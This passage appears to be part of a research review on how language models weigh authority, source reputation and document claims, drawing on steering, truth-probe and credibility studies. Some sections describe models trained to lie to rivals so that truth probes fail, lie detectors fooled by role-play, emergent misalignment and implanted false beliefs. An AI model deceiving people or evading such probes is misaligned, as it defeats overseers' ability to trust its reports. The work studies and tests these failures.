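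They then isolated the part of the activations that differed between source and user, and added it at the tokens that named the speaker. Making the source look like the user removed 55 to 61 percent of the difference in agreement. Shih and colleagues' method of computing gap closure would put the results in both directions between 113 and 125 percent, much more than the 68 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. But editing the activations at those tokens is close to rewriting the prompt. It shows that the attribution matters, but gives less evidence of how the model weighs it when choosing an answer.

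### Decoding authority without controlling the answer

Shih and colleagues found the clearest difference between decoding and control with facts about states and countries. They computed a direction on one kind of fact and used it to read authority from prompts about the other. It separated high- from low-authority prompts with a score of at least 0.995 out of 1. But exchanging coordinates along it at any single layer had an effect of at most 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other, compared with authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492.

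The high decoding scores are not very surprising, since the prompts contain different words and a model has to represent those words somehow. The weak effects are hard to interpret because this test used a direction from another kind of fact and edited one layer at a time, and each choice had already reduced the effect in the earlier experiments. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try repeated exchanges here. So the result doesn't show that the model ignores authority on these questions, or that it lacks a usable direction for them.

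Changing the prompt's wording gives better evidence that a readable authority direction isn't enough to make the model rely on authority. The team added redundant statements, such as identifying each place with itself, that left the facts and the correct answers unchanged. The authority gap fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states, while the activations retained about 90 percent of their encoding of authority. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. The activations still distinguished which claim was a rumor, but this now made little difference to the model's answer. Something else must determine how much the authority signal affects the answer, and nobody has identified it.

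Kumar and Chopra found a similar result in Google's Gemma-4. The "verified source" note changed 62.9 percent of its correct answers, and their direction tracked whether an endorsement was present. Yet removing the direction lowered agreement with the wrong source only from 58.7 to 55.8 percent. Adding it to prompts with no endorsement changed 10.6 percent of answers at the best setting, but only 1.7 percent in a rerun at the same setting. Since Gemma-4 does respond to authority, it must either use another direction or represent authority in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

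Such dissociations are common for other concepts. Tiwari and colleagues found one for truth. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as the one between a category and its members were linearly decodable in four models. In one of these models, Qwen3-14B, the directions only weakly controlled word predictions.

### Does authority erase the right answer?

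Joswin and colleagues were more pessimistic about a general trust direction. They tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on medical questions followed by hints from people of different ranks. A physician's wrong hint lowered accuracy from roughly 60 percent to 15 percent in Llama, 29 percent in Qwen and 34 percent in Gemma. Hints from lower-ranked people had less effect.

The researchers used the logit lens to find the first layer from which the hinted answer stayed clearly ahead of the correct one, which was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference back to the same question without a hint changed 63 to 82 percent of answers to the hinted option. The average of these differences over all questions changed at most 7 percent, no better than a random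 vector. They concluded that there is no general-purpose "trust more" direction.

The choice of layer is a simpler explanation. By that layer, the activation probably contains the letter the model is about to output. The difference for one question would then mostly encode an answer letter, such as B, and averaging over questions with different hinted letters would cancel it out. A signal about authority could exist in earlier layers and still be too weak to see in that average.

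Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide evidence for this order of events in the same Llama model. They studied questions that the model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. When they copied last-token activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, the correct answer began to recover at around layer 12. The answer became readable only after layer 16. Disabling a few attention heads in the earlier layers removed most of the agreement with the user and barely lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carried the opinion. They didn't vary the speaker's authority, so it is unknown whether authority changes how strongly these heads act.

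Mammen and colleagues' steering experiment also suggests looking in earlier layers. They computed a vector from correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without naming either. Subtracting it worked best in the middle layers, where it restored much of the accuracy lost to physicians' wrong hints. This makes a general authority direction more plausible. However, the vector also contains differences in formality and technical detail, and a vector that weakened every hint equally would restore the same accuracy.

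Joswin and colleagues further argue that authority erases the correct answer from the model. They trained probes to read the correct option from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to questions on which the physician's hint had changed the model's answer. In Gemma, accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent. A probe that found no information should score about 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, so the much lower score means that the probe was reliably reading something else, most likely the hinted option.

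The model answered these questions correctly before the hint, so the probe could have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. This would fit what Chen, Ying and colleagues found in the late attention heads, which encoded the correct answer when the model was going to give it and the user's wrong answer when the model was going to agree with the user.

One of Joswin and colleagues' own examples is also hard to reconcile with erasure. Gemma was asked about a patient with untreated diabetes. It reasoned correctly, both with and without a physician's wrong hint, that the urine would be low in bicarbonate, but with the hint it then chose the option that listed high bicarbonate. At least in that case, the hint changed the answer without removing the knowledge needed to get it right.

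## When a model repeats a document's claim, does it also come to represent it as true?

A language model that reads "Paris is in England" and answers "England" may only be reporting what the document says, as someone might when asked about a novel. If the model has accepted the claim, it should also use the claim to answer questions that aren't about the document, for instance by telling a traveler to take pounds to Paris. Context-following rates can't distinguish the two, since the model answers "England" either way. Researchers have therefore looked for directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones, and tested whether context shifts a claim's representation along them.

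### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected short, uncontroversial statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and recorded a model's activations at the end of each statement. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements gives a direction, and a statement's coordinate along it serves as its truth score. The scores generalized well from one set of statements to another, and moving activations along the direction made a model more likely to label a false statement true.

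Some early truth probes failed on negated sentences, and Bürger and colleagues (2024) argued that truth needs two dimensions to cover them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a more recent hypothesis that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. "The truth direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction computed from a particular set of statements, which the original work presented without a preceding document.

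### What a document changes

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors with and without a passage in four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to give the true answer in one prompt and the false answer in another, and subtracted the second activation from the first. If v₀ is the result without a passage and v₁ the result with one, their two measures are

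θ = arccos[(v₁ · v₀) / (|v₁| |v₀|)] and relative magnitude = |v₁|² / |v₀|².

For example, if v₀ is (1, 0) and v₁ is (1, 1), the passage has turned the vector by 45 degrees and doubled its squared length.

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and most alike in the middle layers, though they never coincided. In the final layer, the two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, usually distinguished a relevant passage from random text by turning the vector further, while the two smaller ones, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, mostly did so by lengthening it. Adarsh and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models have fewer dimensions in which to keep directions apart, but the models also differ in family and training.

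Passages that contradicted a model's memory turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it, but in three of the four models, agreeing passages lengthened the final-layer vector more. In Llama, for example, the relative magnitude was 1.34 for agreeing passages and 1.20 for contradicting ones.

The angle θ compares two vectors but does not measure where a claim falls along either, so a large angle does not mean that a false claim has moved toward "true". Each prompt also told the model which answer to give, so the vector for a single statement includes any difference between an instruction to say yes and an instruction to say no. Steering along averaged truth vectors nearly always reversed the dictated answer in three of the models, but the angle was only weakly related to changes in the models' output probabilities.

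Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise labeled "correct" or "incorrect" and then measured the truth score that probes gave a related hypothesis. On school science questions, one probe trained without premises gave hypotheses in Llama2-7b an average score of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. So context moves claims along a direction that was computed without it. But replacing the premise with random characters changed individual scores by about as much on average, which makes it hard to interpret any single shift as a change of belief.

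The "incorrect" labels let Schouten and colleagues test whether a model represents a premise as true because the text asserts it. If so, labeling a supporting premise incorrect should cancel or reverse its support for the hypothesis. The label should make no difference if the model relies on what it learned in training about the premise. The probe's average score for supported hypotheses fell from 0.78 to 0.59 when the premise was labeled incorrect, so the probe mostly followed what the text asserted.

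The result was different for descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. Hypotheses such as "The children are wet" had an average score of 0.67 when the text affirmed a supporting premise and 0.71 when the text denied it. The model had no prior knowledge of the pictures, so the probe may have been responding to related content whether the text affirmed or denied it.

The team compared two versions of OLMo and found that the later layers of the instruction-tuned one were more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with the model's own evaluation.

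In a causal test on Llama2-13b, they also moved the activations of affirmed premises toward "false" and measured the hypothesis's position along the same direction. Hypotheses that followed from the premise lost up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones gained, so the position of one statement affects the position of the next. However, they edited the activations at the word "correct" and the period after it, so the edit may have worked much like changing the word to "incorrect". A model that only tracked what the text asserts would respond the same way.

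### Claims that are neither true nor false

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied two kinds of claim with no real-world truth value. One kind came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The other used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They trained probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from all others, then relabeled one of the two kinds as true and retrained the probes.

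Relabeling the invented claims changed up to 40 percent of the probe's classifications, with the maximum in a set of word definitions, while relabeling fiction changed at most 8.2 percent. The models' activations stayed the same, so these changes reflect a shift in the probe's boundary, not anything the models learned from context. They still matter for documents, which often describe people and products that are new to the model, because the boundary between true and untrue seems to be least settled for claims about unfamiliar things.

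Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since models have probably read about Bikini Bottom in training. Spelling could also contribute, because the fictional names had different letter patterns from all the other statements.

### Shifts over a conversation

The largest shifts along a truth direction occur in conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes–no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and measured how far the activations separated factual answers from false ones. When they told the model it was "opposite day", the separation reversed. They suspected that their direction reflected which answer the prompt required, so they added opposite-day examples to the data used to train the direction and recomputed it.

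Even the improved direction reversed in longer conversations. After an exchange in which the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and call itself a god, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones. Answers to general science questions kept roughly the same scores. Replaying a script that Gemma had not written had a similar effect. The 12-billion-parameter version shifted somewhat less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version hardly shifted.

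In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. The scores barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role a model is playing, and that "belief" is too strong a word for them.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that assigning a model a role often changes very little about which claims it represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and other historical figures, and scored how true the model internally represented claims that people of the time believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Prompting reliably made the model answer in character, but it still represented these claims much like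 other false statements. On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the claims' scores by only 0.05.

Training that caused emergent misalignment had a larger effect, raising the scores of claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, becomes broadly malicious.

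But in *Believe It or Not* (2025), when researchers used a prompt to implant a false fact, the claim was more similar to known truths than to known falsehoods according to a standard truth probe, and the original fact looked false. A document that states a claim is probably closer to this kind of prompt than to one that assigns a character. The studies also used different models, claims and probes, so the difference in results may have another cause.

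### Two readings

These shifts could mean that the model updates a belief, treating the document's claim as a fact about the world while the document is in its context. They could instead mean that the probe tracks what is true within the text or role at hand, while the model's beliefs about the world stay the same.

The swings during the two-sided argument fit the second reading better, since a belief should not reverse each time the speaker changes. The story result is less clear, because if the probe simply tracked truth within the text, a story about life inside the sun should also have shifted the probe's output. The second reading holds only if the model treats a question asked after the story as being about the real world.

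A truth probe trained in the usual way can't answer this question, because it could be measuring the answer the task requires instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes this flaw in a different setting. Models in that study learned to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be measuring either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 on rival cases, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations.

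The same ambiguity affects documents. In training statements without context, "true in the world" and "true as far as this text goes" have identical labels. When a document contradicts the facts, the labels are opposite, and so

score for truth in the text = 1 − score for truth in the world.

A probe that scores 0.1 on real-world truth therefore scores 0.9 on truth according to the document. The model may have come to represent the document's claims as true, or the probe may always have tracked what the text says.

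von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how much this matters in practice. They had models play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who reject established facts, then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements, much like Marks and Tegmark's, scored 0.607. When a correct answer broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer obeyed it, the same probe scored 0.070. It strongly preferred the obedient falsehood.

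The team then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the model had been told to answer falsely. It scored 0.976 on the character prompts, so a probe can still detect what the ordinary assistant would call true while the model plays a flat-earther, though the model may not be using that information. This favors the second reading, at least for role-play. Other confounds probably remain, because an older probe passed all three of the team's tests for confounds in Gemma 4 and still scored 0.171 on the character prompts.

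### Asking outside the document

A better test would be to look at what the model does with the claim when nobody asks about the document, such as when the conversation moves on to travel plans while the document about Paris is still in the context.

| Test | If the model accepted the claim | If it was only reporting |
|---|---|---|
| "According to the document, where is Paris?" | England | England |
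| "According to the document, what currency would I need in Paris?" | Pounds | Pounds |
| "I'm off to Paris. What currency should I take?" | Pounds | Euros |
| Truth score of "Paris is in England" during the last question | High | Low |

The second question checks that the model can draw the inference at all. Putting the same sentence in a novel gives a baseline for how the model reports a claim without accepting it. For the last row, researchers would need to train a probe on documents that agree with the facts and documents that contradict them, labeling each claim by whether it is true in the world. They could then change the probe's score while the model answers the travel question and see whether the currency in its answer changes.

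A test of whether a model accepts a retrieved document's claim has to keep the document in the context. Reading the document does not change the model's weights, so any acceptance lasts only while the document is there. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) checks whether a model believes its own false answers by showing them to the same model in a fresh context, without the original instructions. This method works well when the model was instructed to lie, but here it would also remove the document, and the model would answer as if it had never seen it.

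Sturgeon and colleagues ran similar tests on role-play. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on it. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama defended the claims of its character's era 14 percent of the time and reasoned from them 35 percent. The model with emergent misalignment defended false claims 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them 82 percent.

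Models given a more intensive form of character training defended their claims about as often as models with emergent misalignment (62 percent), but their truth scores shifted less than half as much. Behavior and probes can therefore give different results, and neither is enough alone. The challenge also appealed to authority ("Many experts disagree"), so backing down could reflect deference to experts as well as weak belief.

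These distinctions limit what researchers can call a "trust" direction. Most of the experiments on context-following and authority asked for the disputed fact, which a model can supply by reporting what the document says. Zhao and colleagues found that steering a model toward the document made the conflict between the document and the model's memory easier to detect, which suggests that the model can give the document's answer while still representing the disagreement. Under the definition that Lasnier and colleagues borrowed, trust means being vulnerable to another party's actions. A model that says Paris is in England but recommends euros has not relied on the document in that sense, although its wrong answer does just as much harm to someone who asked where Paris is. The direction that produced the answer would be better named for context-following.

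## Do models carry reputations for named publishers?

Most of the experiments on authority used generic sources, such as a professor, a physician or an unverified rumor. Documents on the web usually come from named publishers, and a model's training data may include a great deal about them. If the model has learned that Reuters is usually accurate and the National Enquirer often isn't, it could use this to weigh a document, even when the prompt doesn't describe the source.

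### Choosing between sources

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six providers for preferences among news outlets, research journals and online shops. In a direct test, they asked which of two sources was better. In an indirect one, they gave the model two news stories with the same meaning, labeled each with a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They paired every source with every other, balanced the order, and computed

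preference percentage = comparisons the source won / comparisons it took part in.

A model that judged only the content would pick each source about 50 percent of the time. Larger models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, had strong preferences, and their rankings correlated strongly with one another. The smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak preferences.

The models' preferences depended on the topic. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent of the time for papers on computer vision. A single credibility score per source could not produce this pattern. Preferences among news outlets depended less on the topic, perhaps because most outlets cover many topics.

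Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in only 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle. Models also treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as different levels of prestige, although the two give the same information.

Preferring the better-known outlet is reasonable when two stories say the same thing, since the model has little else to go on. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested models on real articles that differed in content. For each of 3,855 news events, they gave models three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles,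 the choices largely followed the names, so right-leaning articles did well under left-leaning or centrist labels. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

These results show that a source's name can outweigh its content when a model selects what to read or recommend, but not that the model is more likely to believe a claim from an outlet it prefers.

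### How accurate are the reputations?

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compares models' ratings of news outlets with those of human experts. In the 2025 version, the researchers gave nine models the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model didn't know the site. The models saw no articles, so their ratings had to come from memory.

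On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. Disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain the lower figure, because the six sets of ratings combined in the reference list were largely consistent. The models seem to share many of their errors, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a rating is right.

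Some errors came from confusing one organization with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones rated them anyway and made more mistakes. Compared with the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models' ratings favored left-leaning outlets over right-leaning ones.

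A model's stated rating may not predict its choices. Khan and colleagues found that agreement between their direct and indirect tests varied widely across models and types of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared the preferences models stated with those they showed when two sources contradicted each other. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

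Schuster and colleagues' main experiment shows that a name can matter even if the model has never seen it. They invented people, places and products, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured the effect as

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources).

A model's source preference is 0.12 if the probability it gives a birth date rises from 0.50 without sources to 0.62 when that date comes from a civil registry and the rival date comes from a social media user. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. A model could therefore prefer The New York Times to an anonymous account just because the name sounds like a newspaper's,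 even if the model has stored no reputation for the Times.

Even an accurate reputation may have little influence on what a model concludes. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment. The distinction is based on a benchmark from *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 models and 670,000 trials. A source's popularity changed the models' answers more than its reliability did, and both effects were small. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found somewhat more encouraging results. The ranking of sources implied by models' behavior closely matched the researchers' own judgments of quality, although every model was far from perfect.

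### Changing only the masthead

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for these reputations inside vision-language models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They rendered six articles on uncontroversial subjects as screenshots of news pages, put the name of one of eight outlets in the masthead, and asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Their credibility score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which equals the log-odds of "Yes" if the model must choose between the two words.

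The table compares the scores with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. Lower ratings mean more factual reporting.

| Outlet | Model's credibility score | Media Bias/Fact Check rating |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 6.32 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | 5.80 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | 4.42 | 1.8 |
| BBC | 3.91 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | 1.48 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | 1.06 | 6.0 |
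| The Sun | −0.66 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 8.0 |

The scores span 10.9 log-odds. Counting only the two words, the probability of "Yes" is 99.8 percent for The New York Times and 1 percent for the National Enquirer.

The rank correlation with the ratings site is 0.88, but with only eight outlets the 95 percent interval is 0.26 to 1.00. Most of the correlation comes from separating the four reputable outlets from the four tabloids. A model that got this division right and ordered each group at random would score 0.76 on average. Among the tabloids, Qwen ranked the Daily Mail first, then the Daily Mirror, then The Sun, the reverse of the site's order. Liao and Cao call the Daily Mail the clearest misrating, since the model rated it mildly credible and the site puts it in its low-credibility tier. They also count ranking the BBC below The Guardian as an error, although the site ranks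 it there too.

The range varied from 3.3 to 10.9 across five wordings of the question, and the original wording gave the widest range. When the question asked about trust, the ranking of the outlets had a correlation of only 0.48 with the original ranking. The gap between reputable and disreputable outlets still persisted in Chinese and Spanish, and screenshots of seven real news sites gave a range of 9.25.

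Layout may contribute a little. Liao and Cao say they held it fixed, but their design pairs the four reputable outlets with a broadsheet layout and the other four with a tabloid one. Pages with no masthead differed by only about one unit of log-odds between the two layouts, so layout can't explain most of the effect.

The model also associates reputations with publishers' logos, not only with their names. When a page showed the logo but hid the name, the scores still spanned 7.1 log-odds. The BBC scored 5.92 with its logo and 3.91 with its name, while the National Enquirer's logo had much less effect than its name.

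### Brand against content

Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article with the same facts to compare the outlet's influence with the article's. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The table gives the average credibility scores.

| Outlet | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
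| Reputable | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| Disreputable | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet determines whether the score is positive or negative. In a regression on both factors, with both on the same scale, the outlet's coefficient was 1.79 times the content's (2.92 versus 1.62).

Liao and Cao conclude that the model defers to the brand over the evidence. The model could detect the evidence, because when they asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended strongly on the content and hardly at all on the outlet. But their main question was whether the page came from a credible *news source*, and one sloppy article should not change anyone's opinion of Reuters much. Asking whether the article's claims were true would test deference better.

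The ratio also depends on the materials, since more extreme outlets would raise it and a larger difference between the articles would lower it. In the same test on seven vision-language models, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44, and five of them had a ratio above 1.

Better sourcing raised the score by 3.29 for reputable outlets and 3.21 for disreputable ones. Bayes' rule predicts that the effects of two independent pieces of evidence add in this way. The model starts from very different scores for different outlets, but it still uses the article when the outlet is well known.

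In this setting, Qwen's score barely changed when the byline named the journalist Bob Woodward instead of "a contributor", or when a claim was attributed to a named expert. A web address in the browser bar had a large effect, even with no masthead. The studies in which a physician's or professor's endorsement changed a model's answer asked the model about the disputed fact, while this one asked about the publisher, so the results don't conflict.

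### Finding the reputation inside the network

Liao and Cao first trained a linear probe to tell reputable outlets from disreputable ones using the activations at the last token. The probe scored perfectly at every layer, including layer 1, where the network has done almost no processing. But new probes trained on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each outlet a fixed random label, still averaged 64 percent. The perfect score may reflect a shortcut, such as recognizing each outlet's name, so it is poor evidence of where credibility is represented.

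Memorized names can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, though, because it was also near its maximum for outlets left out of training. The two layouts are a likely explanation. If every reputable outlet appears on a broadsheet page, a probe that detects the layout will classify a new outlet correctly.

They then trained a regression probe to predict the credibility score itself, again testing it on outlets it had not seen. This is harder because the probe has to place The Guardian below Reuters and the National Enquirer well below The Sun. The share of variance it explained rose through the middle layers and peaked at 0.79 in layer 19 of 28. A predictor that knew only which group an outlet belonged to would explain about half the variance, so the probe seems to capture differences within the groups too. However, the score is the model's own answer, and a probe in the later layers may be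 reading that answer as it forms.

For a causal test, they patched activations between pages with the Daily Mail's masthead and pages with the National Enquirer's, which share the tabloid layout. They copied the last token's activation at one layer from a Daily Mail run into an Enquirer run, and measured

transfer = (patched score − Enquirer score) / (Daily Mail score − Enquirer score).

A transfer of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the Enquirer page scored as high as the Daily Mail's.

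| Layer | 1–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.01 or less | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With average scores of −4.59 and 1.48, a transfer of 0.37 would raise the Enquirer's score to about −2.3, and a transfer of 0.85 would raise it to about 0.6. The model's answer therefore changes from "No" to "Yes" by layer 21.

Liao and Cao's experiment supports the claim that information about the outlet's credibility reaches the last token in layers 19 to 21. They describe credibility as "causally formed" in those layers, but the model could have retrieved the outlet's reputation much earlier, at the masthead tokens, and patching only the last token would miss this. Paraselli and colleagues similarly found that part of a conflict over facts is resolved at the tokens that name the subject.

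A second model, InternVL3-8B, showed a similar rise about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Liao and Cao treat the two models as independent, but InternVL3-8B is built on a Qwen2.5 language model, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be between unrelated models.

They used the same method to compare the routes that brand and content take through the model. In one set of patches, the two pages differed only in outlet, and in the other, they differed only in the quality of their sourcing. Average transfer in layers 19 to 21 was 0.76 for outlet and 0.75 for content, and the two were nearly equal in other layers as well. They conclude that brand and content feed one shared readout, and that brand outweighs content because it makes a larger difference there, 10.4 log-odds against 3.6 in the pairs they patched.

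This is plausible, and it fits how the two effects add up. But matching transfer shows only that both kinds of information reach the last token at about the same depth. The two kinds could still lie along different directions until the final layer combines them. The depth also depends on the pair of pages, since transfer at layer 18 was already 0.46 in these comparisons but only 0.05 for the Daily Mail patch.

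In a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 20, one feature was active for The New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. Steering with the second feature also changed the score for outlets other than the eight used to choose it. Nobody has compared this second feature with the authority direction that Shih and colleagues found in a text-only Qwen model, or tested whether it affects which of two conflicting claims a model accepts.

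### Where could reputations come from?

Yang and Menczer suggest that models learn an outlet's reputation by summarizing descriptions of it in their training data, which would explain why models from different companies agree so closely. Khan and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea by counting how often outlets' names occurred near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. But the counts included both praise and criticism, so the test doesn't rule out the explanation.

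Later training also affects which publishers a model prefers. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had markedly different preferences from Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Yao and colleagues found that later training rarely reverses a model's ranking of professors and strangers, but this may not extend to publishers.

A model could also learn which sources are reliable without reading any description of them. If a publisher's statements help predict the rest of the training text, the model might learn to absorb more from that publisher. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B in two stages.

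The researchers took questions about famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, as in "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Separate training texts defined the aliases, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a meaningless tag that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag always fit the answers to the questions, and definitions with a second tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions about them. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

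The model answered questions better when a definition had carried the reliable tag. In the second stage, it saw no questions that could show which definitions were useful, so the first stage must have changed how much it learned from definitions with each tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

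The model's preference for the reliable tag also grew with that tag's reliability. If a tag was right only half the time, the model didn't distinguish between the two tags. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time, its record outweighed the evidence about individual definitions, and the model absorbed its occasional false definitions more than the other tag's occasional true ones.

When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This suggests that part of the effect may be learned distrust of the unreliable source rather than extra trust in the reliable one. However, the researchers can't explain the result, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages.

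The researchers suggest that the first stage aligns the weight changes produced by a reliable definition with those that help answer questions about it. They measured higher alignment for the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on the new definitions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead explains the effect as an inference about whether the source is reliable, and attributes a similar finding to a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues.

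Reputations formed this way may leave no trace that a probe can detect when the model answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to detect, from the activations for a question, which tag had accompanied the alias's definition, but the probes failed with the word order used in the main experiment. The model had absorbed more from the reliable source but apparently kept no accessible record of which source it was. In Liao and Cao's setting, by contrast, the publisher's name is in the context, so the model can use what it has learned about that publisher. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no advantage for the reliable source when they put the definitions into the prompt, so their experiment explains how a source's record might influence learning, but not how a publisher's name affects trust in a retrieved document.

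They call their own datasets toy examples, and the evidence from more realistic text is mixed. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that adding a fixed string to useful training documents made a model better at answering questions about them. But Allen-Zhu and Li defined usefulness by how often documents covered a subject, not by their accuracy.

*Believe It or Not* includes a larger test with ordinary prose. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. These changes did not affect how far the models absorbed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the models absorb the claims less on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

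This counts against famous names having a strong effect on what a model learns, but the experiment would probably have missed a moderate effect. The main training runs used 40,000 documents, all supporting the same claim. With that much repetition, the model could have learned the claim even from a source it barely trusted. The documents also gave the model no chance to learn that one institution was more accurate than another. The first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment was designed to teach that kind of difference.

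## Do models judge a source by its substance or by how it sounds?

A model often has no reputation to go on, because the source is a colleague in a chat or an unfamiliar web page. It can still check the claim against the evidence offered, or it can go by how the text sounds. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested which of these models do by giving them impossible statistics. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use a text's label or its style to work out who is giving an instruction. Both studies conclude that style influences models more, over evidence in the first study and over labels in the second. The evidence for this is good, but in the first study it varies widely by subject.

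### Statistics that can't be right

Pradhan and Goley wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources disagree about a number and asked a model for its best estimate. In the venture-capital thread, the number is the percentage of customers a company retains. A senior partner guesses 85, a bank such as Goldman Sachs reports 82, and an executive at a client company says 80. An analyst who has run the data says 49. Similar threads covered the return on a marketing campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

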